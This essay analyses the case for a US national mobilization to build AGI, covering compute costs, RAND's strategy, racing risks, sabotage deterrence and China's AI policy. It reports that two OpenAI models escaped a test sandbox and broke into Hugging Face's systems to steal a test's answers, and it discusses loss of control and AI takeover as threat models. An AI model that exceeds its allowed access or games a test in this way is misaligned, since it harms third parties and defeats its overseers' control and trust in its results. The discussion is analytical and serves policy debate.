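Even a planner who knew the date wouldn't know how much to build. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

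Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a harder contest. If those two rates held for three years, the cost would fall almost 15,000-fold on MATH 500 and about 34-fold on AIME 2024.

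Electricity use doesn't fall as fast as prices, because prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which don't save power. All these figures also describe how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, but the builder of the first AGI has to pay before the price falls. The gain that matters for that builder is in training efficiency, which Aschenbrenner put at about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year.

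Small errors in that rate still have large effects. Suppose a planner assumes that training efficiency will double every year and concludes that AGI in four years will need 100 GW. If efficiency actually quadruples every year, the same system will need a sixteenth as much power, or about 6 GW. If efficiency doesn't improve at all, it will need 1,600 GW, which nobody could build in that time.

A public buildout would also be a bet on one method, ever-larger language models. RAND, a research organization that has long advised the US government, asks in its *Research and Commentary* how resilient American innovation would be if breakthroughs came from something else. Chips designed for today's models would be less adaptable than power plants, which could serve almost any method.

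Advocates of a buildout reasonably reply that cheaper AI can raise the total demand for compute. Economists call this a rebound. Britain, for example, burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. When the price of a task drops 13-fold, total spending on it rises only if people have it done more than 13 times as often.

Demand has not fallen so far. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. A company that spends four times as much while costs fall 13-fold could do about 52 times as much work of the same difficulty, but in practice much of the extra money goes into training and harder tasks.

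Lower prices may not be the main cause of this growth, since the models have also become much more useful. But the skeptics are wrong if they mean that efficiency will soon leave data centers empty. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", and companies are spending as if they agree.

The same evidence is a problem for supporters of mobilization because it gives another reason to ask what government money would add. In the third quarter, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, equivalent in computing capacity to about 2 million H100s. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster of 2026 to have half that capacity. Forecasts that count speculative data centers also overstate how certain future electricity use is.

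Efficiency also weakens the claim that a lead in compute would last. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If that continued, a rival with modest hardware could soon run something comparable to the first AGI. The rival still couldn't run nearly as many copies, and the leader might have a better model by then. So the advantage from compute would come mainly from scale and staying ahead, and much less from being the only country with a particular ability.

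A national target in FLOP or gigawatts could also mislead planners by missing much of what makes hardware useful. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because an agent's speed also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

### RAND's case for keeping options open

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (2026) starts from the premise that the course of AI is too uncertain for the United States to commit to one plan. It proposes a strategy called Freedom of Action, under which the country would spend money now so that it can choose later (quoted and summarized in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*).

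Under the strategy, the government would invest in AI safety and prepare society for disruption. It would learn to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, including the compute behind it, and develop technology to verify international agreements. It would overhaul the national security agencies. It would also help citizens, companies and officials respond to AI, partly by writing emergency plans.

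RAND compares seven strategies, including American dominance, a worldwide moratorium, and letting markets accelerate AI. The right choice depends on five questions that nobody can answer yet.

| Open question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defenses | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it is more attractive | Restrain or suppress it, or protect people in other ways |
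| Can countries agree on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become available | Restraint would take coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense if the US can stay ahead | No country can dictate terms through AI |
| Can governments suppress AI programs? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can press ahead while others hold back |

A fast national buildout makes the most sense if danger isn't close and a decisive advantage is possible. A short timeline may make that combination less likely, because very capable AI in 2029 would leave little time to make it safe. By RAND's reasoning, someone who becomes more confident in a short timeline might shift toward seeking more time instead of building faster.

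Other RAND researchers reach similar conclusions. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) recommends "no-regret steps", which are worth taking however AI develops. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the government concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI. Frelinger and Mueller say their plan is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it.

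Holding off on mobilization would still require government action. RAND warns that the United States may have to build its freedom of action "proactively", because it can't count on having as much time to adapt as it had with nuclear weapons. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the strategy would take a lot of public money. He compares current US policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

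But the four parts, as Clark describes them, don't include a program to build power plants or data centers, and a country that hasn't built generating capacity by 2030 has also lost an option. Preserving freedom of action in infrastructure would probably mean approving sites, planning transmission lines and paying small deposits for equipment, which keep a large buildout possible without committing anyone to it.

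### When building early pays: an illustration

The disagreement is easier to see as a calculation. Building early pays if

p × e × L > C

where p is the chance of AGI before a chosen deadline, L is the loss from being unprepared if it comes, e is the share of that loss that the buildout averts, and C is the buildout's cost. Advocates and critics argue mostly about p, but e matters exactly as much.

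Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. A program to build 10 GW of AI data centers would therefore cost $380 billion up front, plus $36 billion to run them for the four years that the chips might last, so C is $416 billion. Suppose L is $10 trillion, about a third of a year's US GDP. This value of L, like the values of p and e below, is invented for illustration.

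| Chance of AGI (p) | Share of loss averted (e) | Expected benefit | Worth $416 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2% | $180 billion | No |
| 70% | 5% | $350 billion | No |
| 30% | 20% | $600 billion | Yes |
| 10% | 50% | $500 billion | Yes |

Even someone who is 90% sure of AGI should reject the program in the top row, while even someone who gives AGI a 10% chance should accept the one in the bottom row. If AGI were certain, the buildout would still have to avert more than 4.2% of the loss to be worth its cost.

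That bar is higher than it may sound, because e is a product of several uncertain factors. The data centers have to open in time, which long lead times make doubtful. The country has to be short of compute rather than good research or secure models. And the extra compute has to prevent a good part of the harm. If the first condition has a 50% chance, the second has a 40% chance, and the extra compute then averts a quarter of the loss, e is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. Only what the government adds counts, so anything companies would have built anyway reduces e further.

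The best reply is that $10 trillion is far too low for L. If falling behind meant permanent subordination to a rival, L might be $100 trillion or more, and building would be worthwhile in every row of the table. This explains why people who believe in a permanent advantage care so little about the price. But the same assumption would justify almost any program with a small chance of helping, including several that conflict with one another. A government would still have to compare 10 GW of data centers with better security for model weights, which costs much less and might avert more of the same loss.

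Advocates can also argue that C is too high, because companies would rent the data centers and repay most of the cost. If rent covered three-quarters of it, the public cost would fall to $104 billion and, at a 70% chance of AGI, the program would need to avert only 1.5% of the loss. But the easier it is to find tenants, the more likely private companies would have built the data centers themselves, so strong commercial demand reduces e as well as C.

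Waiting can be worth more than building now, even when building now passes the test. Suppose p is 30% and e is 20%, so that building now has an expected net benefit of $184 billion. Suppose also that a year's evidence is equally likely to raise p to 50% or lower it to 10%, and that the government will build only if p rises.

| Choice | Share of loss averted after a year's wait | Expected net benefit |
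| --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | No wait | $184 billion |
| Wait and do nothing | 10% | $42 billion |
| Wait, but spend $8 billion on sites, permits and deposits | 18% | $234 billion |

Preparation is the best option here because it keeps most of the benefit of an early start while the government learns whether it needs the rest. It costs $8 billion, about 2% of the full cost. Doing nothing is the worst option by a wide margin, so the claim that mobilization is premature is a good argument against buying 10 GW of data centers but a poor argument against preparing to buy them.

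The result depends on learning something during the year. If p were still 30% a year later, waiting and preparing would be worth only $116 billion, and the government should have built at once. This is a problem for critics who say the date of AGI is unknowable, because waiting doesn't help if the uncertainty never shrinks. They need to believe that new evidence will arrive and to say in advance what would change their minds.

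Some useful evidence should arrive in 2027. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly with newer models, and it will become clear whether Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 was right. The case for waiting would be much weaker if reviewers began accepting papers that AI agents had written without help and the models started to meet Epoch AI's employee standard. If neither happened despite another year of record spending on compute, a government that had paid only for permits and deposits would have lost very little.

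## The case that mobilization makes AI more dangerous

As AGI gets closer, doubts about timing matter less, but the objection that mobilization is dangerous gets stronger, because it assumes that very capable AI may arrive soon and that nobody yet knows how to control it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as their designers and users intend), put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

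If he is right, faster construction of chip factories and power plants would bring the dangerous systems closer without necessarily bringing the plan closer.

### Less time for safety work

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), grants for the sake of argument that AGI is near and that its owner could dominate everyone else, but still argues that racing is a mistake. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a better one replaces it. Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project would put the United States about two years ahead of schedule. If AGI would otherwise take five years, the project's success would remove 40% of the time left for safety work.

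Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need capable models, both to study and to do some of the research. They also argue that a country with a long lead has time to stop near the end and make its system safe. Suppose the United States could build AGI in 48 months and its closest rival in 54, and that mobilization saves the United States a year. If the rival's timeline stayed the same, the American lead would grow from six months to 18.

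| Case | US can build AGI | Rival can build AGI | Longest the US can wait and still be first | Part of that time with near-AGI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mobilization | Month 48 | Month 54 | 54 months | 6 months |
| Mobilization, rival unaffected | Month 36 | Month 54 | 54 months | 18 months |
| Mobilization, rival also saves a year | Month 36 | Month 42 | 42 months | 6 months |

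Mobilization can't add time because the limit is the date the rival would reach AGI. At best, it replaces a year of work on weaker models with a year of work on stronger ones, which could be a very good trade. But this works only if the rival doesn't speed up in response or steal the model, and if the leader holds back for 18 months with AGI within reach. Restricting the rival's chips or guarding model weights better would slow the rival, which adds time without requiring the United States to go faster.

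Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why the ability to hold back matters. Safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, while other research raises the level it has reached. The developer has to stop when its capability is about to exceed the safe level. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, and finding one is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

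OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is some evidence on both points. Two of its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), so a leading developer can still stop, at least briefly. The models were trying to score well on the test, which is very different from trying to seize power, but OpenAI had lost track of what they were doing.

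More compute helps even less with the parts of safety that depend on politics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including a preventive war and the misuse of a perfectly obedient AGI. Technical alignment by itself removes only one of the five, a takeover by AI with goals of its own. The others need laws, agreements between governments and institutions that the public trusts. Building data centers sooner doesn't help legislators pass laws much faster, and a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

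### Why rivals might sabotage a national project

An open attempt to win the AI race could also provoke an attack before it succeeded. This is the central argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

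A government that sees a rival country getting close to superintelligence has a reason to disable the project whether or not the rival can control the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it would let the rival dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

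A government could start by spying on the developer's staff, then use insiders or hackers to sabotage a training run without leaving obvious traces. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants. It could then escalate to missile strikes on data centers, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary.

Defending against all this would be slow. They estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. Anthropic puts a gigawatt-scale site at 18 to 24 months, so an underground version started in January 2027 would open between mid-2031 and early 2037, too late for most short timelines. They therefore reject the Manhattan Project that the congressional commission on China proposed, arguing that satellites could easily find the site, that many of the top researchers it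 needed would be Chinese citizens, and that China would not wait passively for the result.

They also expect a race to make officials accept more danger. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials afraid of losing an AI race might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

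Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that MAIM already described the situation between the leading AI powers. American companies have since built far larger clusters, and fear of sabotage has not visibly slowed them, which is some evidence against the theory. Rivals may regard the clusters as commercial projects, or may not yet believe in superintelligence. A national project would remove much of that doubt even if it used the same chips, because a government that compares its program to the Manhattan Project tells rivals its purpose.

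Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that MAIM would also require developers to keep terrorists from stealing their models while leaving foreign governments able to watch and sabotage the work. The Institute for Progress instead wants data centers that can resist the best foreign spies. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high.

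Hendrycks and colleagues object to one country's bid for sole control of superintelligence, but they support some kinds of mobilization. They want the United States to manufacture more of its own AI chips, partly because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off supply, and they recommend putting large data centers in remote places so that an attack on one would not endanger a city.

### When racing is the best choice

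Sabotage changes the incentives to race as well as the danger of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both held back. The first two rows below use their numbers, and the others use invented numbers to show what would have to change. Only the order of the numbers within each row matters.

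| Assumption | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | This country's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race |
| A race between two countries is riskier than that | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race |
| Racing alone also invites sabotage or disaster | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Do what the rival does |
| A race between two countries is worse than losing | 3 | 4 | -1 | 0 | Do the opposite of the rival |
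| Both of the last two | 3 | 2 | -1 | 0 | Hold back |

Adding risk in the second row makes the race worse for everyone but still leaves each country better off racing. Many warnings about AI races have this weakness. To change a government's choice, critics have to show either that racing alone would fail, perhaps because of the threat of sabotage, or that a shared race would be worse than defeat because the chance of extinction is high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in a footnote that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory.

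In the third row, the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do, so announcing a race can help start one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an example from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The US AI Action Plan had just come out and opened with a line about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark can't show that American language changed Chinese policy, and whether or how far China is racing toward AGI is a separate question.

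### Who would control a single project

Even a project that was safe from rivals and accidents would give a few people an unusual amount of power. A leader who wants to break the law normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would weaken that check. Better alignment would not help, because the AI would be doing what the leader wanted.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, sees an early version of this in DOGE, the US government cost-cutting program that Elon Musk led in 2025. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, he argues that its supporters thought officials should answer mainly to the people at the top, and were drawn to AI as a way to get around those who resisted. He contrasts them with reformers who want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. A national AGI project could serve either approach, depending largely on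 who was in office when it succeeded.

Barnett and Scher compare the dangers of a US national project with those of today's light regulation. They rely on their own judgment and don't assign probabilities.

| Danger | US national project | Light regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control over AI | High | High |
| Misuse, such as by terrorists | Low | High |
| War | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or similar lock-in | High | Medium |

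On these ratings, centralizing the work solves one serious problem and worsens two others. Without centralization, power would still be concentrated in the handful of companies that controlled the leading systems.

The best argument for centralization is still security, since companies may need state help to keep foreign governments from stealing model weights, as RAND found in a report that Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites. One project could also stop with one decision, while five competing companies would each have to trust the other four. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start a project and asks what it would need if it did:

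- rules for reporting dangerous abilities to the leadership, with an emergency channel and protection for staff who dissent
- risk thresholds that halt development, and a safety case before each new stage
- a board of technical experts with legal power, granted by Congress, to block training runs
- auditors, and a risk team separate from the people who manage the risks
- a group that tracks other countries' progress and prepares for crises
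- research on how to verify an international agreement
- limits on how much authority AI systems get over AI research

She recommends reports at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed ability, and whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as hardware, grows by a set factor. In 2025, OpenAI's own rules called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Berg and Ho's project would run a training job about 500 times larger than any before it. Even without counting better algorithms, that increase would trigger about nine reports under OpenAI's factor and only three under Google DeepMind's.

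She suggests modeling the emergency channel on CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The congressional commission asked for multiyear contracts and a DX rating, and neither provides any of these safeguards. The power to stop is probably the hardest safeguard to put into practice. Congress would be funding the project to beat China, so a board that halted it for a year would be working against the project's purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes the problem and wants the leaders to stay willing to abandon the race if they find they can't build AGI safely. That willingness would be much easier to write into the founding law than to add after several hundred billion dollars of spending.

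### Emergency as an argument

Ordinary scrutiny is slow, and people who believe in an emergency tend to see it as an obstacle. *AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of the AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power*, argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate harm from data centers by saying that people are not organized to solve climate change anyway and that AGI has the best chance of doing it. The same reasoning could be used to dismiss any measured harm, because the promised benefit is so large and vague.

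According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, companies and their allies first used the race with China to oppose rules, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust bills in 2022. More recently, the same argument has been used to support subsidies, direct investment and export controls. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

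This is good evidence that companies benefit from the language of emergency, but sellers of compute can lose when the government responds with restrictions instead of subsidies. The AI Now Institute concedes that export controls, which rest on the same security argument, close a huge market to Nvidia and have made both Nvidia and Oracle unhappy.

Farrell is more interested in what the belief does to government. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, he describes a "New Washington Consensus" of four claims: competition with China matters most, AGI is very close, the first country to build it will probably win, and America's control of advanced chips is its great advantage. He thinks Schmidt did more than anyone to spread this view. By August 2025, Schmidt was warning that a fixation on AGI could leave the United States behind China in using existing AI. Farrell took this as a sign that the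 consensus was breaking down. The warnings from AI companies in 2026 suggest that belief in near AGI has since grown, though more of the believers now want to slow down.

In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, Farrell says he suggested to someone close to DOGE that destroying the government's ability to make decisions would harm the country. The reply, in his paraphrase, was "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026." One anonymous conversation is thin evidence, and Farrell accepts that the cuts had many causes. But the reasoning is a problem for supporters of mobilization. Priority ratings, environmental reviews and loan guarantees all need experienced officials, and a belief that AGI will soon replace those officials makes it easier to fire them before the building is done.

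Still, the critique of motives can't settle whether AGI is near. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of extinction also help the industry, because they make AI look powerful. By that reasoning, almost any strong claim about AI counts as advertising, even if it is true. The institute's 2025 description of AI models as shallow also looks inaccurate now. A safer conclusion is that officials who want to skip a review because of an emergency should have to name the delay the review causes and set an end date for the exemption.

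### Short timelines, opposite conclusion

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the pace of progress could then exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" such development.

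The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Many of those who didn't sign do work unrelated to the question, and senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request.

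Dean Ball, who criticized the idea of an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024, had joined OpenAI by then and also signed. He wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it "would be negligent". Another signer, O'Callahan (2026), says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows who signed was sincere, and rejects the charge that the signers wanted to advertise their products or capture their regulators. Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the statement for not going far enough. He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once.

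In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to agree on a shared framework for pacing themselves. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

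The table compares these positions with the five steps of the argument for mobilization.

| Step | Hendrycks and colleagues | Barnett and Scher | "Pacing the Frontier" | The superintelligence ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI may come within a few years | Accept | Accept | Accept that automated AI research may be close | Treats superintelligence as close enough to ban now |
| Compute is decisive | Accept | Accept, and would use control of chips to enforce a halt | No position | Doesn't depend on it |
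| The leader gains a lasting advantage | Possible, but rivals would sabotage the leader first | Possible, but very hard to achieve safely | No position | Doesn't depend on it |
| Private builders are too slow | Reject: companies already run projects on this scale | Reject: they are dangerously fast | Reject: they may become too fast | Rejects it: private development should pause |
| The state should act now | Accept: deterrence, chip security and domestic chip factories | Accept: build the means to halt AI | Accept: build the means to pace AI | Accepts it: a ban and a new department |

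Supporters and critics of mobilization therefore disagree mostly about the fourth step. Both want the government to act soon because AGI may be close, but supporters think the companies are going too slowly and critics think they are going too fast.

Anthropic and OpenAI are on both sides, since Anthropic has also asked for 50 GW and OpenAI for 100 GW a year. These positions don't flatly contradict each other, because a data center can go on serving customers with existing models while a pause stops anyone from training a more capable one. But a larger buildout makes a pause more expensive, because lenders and shareholders are counting on better models for their returns. Axios reported that by July 2026 about 40% of the US stock market's value depended on expectations about AI. Guaranteeing the industry's debts would give the government a financial interest in new models, just as owning shares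 would.

The strongest reply to all these proposals is that if one side holds back, the other takes the lead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are both investing so heavily in it. Even Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check who was cheating. The reply is decisive against an American ban that China ignores, unless the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. It is much weaker against the employees' request, because they are asking for the means to check compliance, which a moratorium currently lacks.

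Some of those means would be far cheaper to install during construction than afterward. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that report their approximate location or that stop working without regular authorization, and cameras that show inspectors whether the declared chips are still in place. A government that pays for data centers, guarantees their suppliers' loans or gives them federal land could require all of these in return. If it builds 50 GW without them, a later agreement will be harder to verify and more expensive to keep.

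## Whether China is mobilizing for the same goal

Nearly every proposal for mobilization describes China as a rival in a race to AGI that chips and power will decide. That is right only if China's leaders want AGI soon, they are building what it needs, and finishing a few months ahead matters. A government could build power plants very quickly for factories and air conditioners without thinking about AGI, or it could want AGI badly but lack the chips.

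### What Beijing wants from AI

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, makes the fullest case that AGI is a top priority for the Communist Party. He traces the goal to a 2017 national plan whose research targets included theory for "general artificial intelligence". In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that China's leaders treat advanced research and wide adoption as two parts of one strategy.

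Much of this depends on how the Chinese term 通用人工智能 is translated. It can mean artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, which would include today's chatbots. The commentary in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which accompanies a translation from the Chinese military's newspaper, criticizes Johnson for not dealing properly with this ambiguity. It adds that the term did not come up in Xi's April 2025 session. Some of Johnson's examples fit general-purpose AI better. In 2023, for instance, more than 120 companies took part in a contest in Inner Mongolia for applications of 通用人工智能, and those applications could only have used AI that already existed.

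The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 is better evidence, because Five-Year Plans shape budgets and careers across the Chinese government. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. One is a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*). It takes up less than half a sentence and has no date. AI Safety in China considers the wording deliberately cautious and thinks the plan is mainly about putting AI to productive use. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Caixin Global, 2026) describes the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued".

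Most of the other analysts agree. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, says the main aims are self-reliance and wide adoption. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in an interview for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that AI is "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most. But he said they see it as a way to improve many industries. A comparison of the arguments quoted in *Comprehensive up-to-date resources* finds "no clear evidence" that senior policymakers believe in short timelines.

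Beijing's choices about hardware support this view. A government that expected AGI by 2029 would want its laboratories to have the best chips available, wherever they were made. Chinese leaders have instead pressed them to use domestic hardware, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026). This slows the laboratories now in return for independence later, which makes little sense if leaders expect the next three years to be decisive.

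The leading laboratories also give away their model weights. Their heads reported no government pressure to stop, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced models. In October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies but exempted technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

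Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears devoted to building AGI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie considers self-improving AI a critical path to AGI. Johnson is therefore right about several of the laboratories, but probably wrong about how urgent the goal is for the state.

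*Wuhan's AI Development*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, is closer to Johnson's view. It describes AGI as a goal that the national government shares, but adds that Chinese organizations may reach it through better algorithms or quite different methods, such as AI that learns by acting in the physical world. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes giving an AI "hands and feet" and letting it learn from the results. If he is right, robots and factories might matter as much as data centers, and counting chips and gigawatts would be a poor way to judge who was ahead.

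### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (2026). The essay warns that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

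The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan also discusses forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and complains that a few rich countries have 87% of the world's large models. The remedies are mild. A follow-up article, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends firm red lines and permanent human control, but also room for industry to experiment. It suggests that countries cooperate first on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief. jacquesthibs notes that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

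Other official writing from 2026 is more skeptical. Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in Hongqi Wengao and also on *Qiushi*'s website, describes AI as a new "production tool" and warns that treating it as a kind of mind could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang wants China to stop copying the Western habit of simply piling up computing power and electricity. In September, China dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering". In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times columnist argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

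The *Qiushi* essay is good evidence that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached the Party's senior publications, but weak evidence that China is racing. A government that took the idea seriously might try to win a race or seek limits, and the essay mostly favors limits. Four days after it appeared, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of their meeting adds little detail.

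### Plenty of power, too few chips

Whatever its leaders think about AGI, China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. China had 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That is an increase of about 409 GW. American developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, which would be a record, according to the Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

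| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New generating capacity | About 409 GW in the year to October 2026 | 53 GW in 2025; 86 GW planned for 2026 |
| Part that is not solar, wind or batteries | About 104 GW | About 6 GW of the 2026 plans |
| Investment by one large company | Alibaba: over $53 billion in three years | Microsoft: $170 billion in 2026 |
| Government money | $138 billion venture fund | Over $5 billion for the Genesis Mission |
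| AI chips | 1.25 million planned for 2026 by Huawei and Cambricon | Broadcom alone: TPUs equal to about 2 million H100s in one quarter |

The power figures are not perfectly comparable. The Chinese increase is net of plants that closed, while the American figures leave out small installations and include batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. With or without adjusting for these differences, China is adding capacity at least about five times as fast as the United States.

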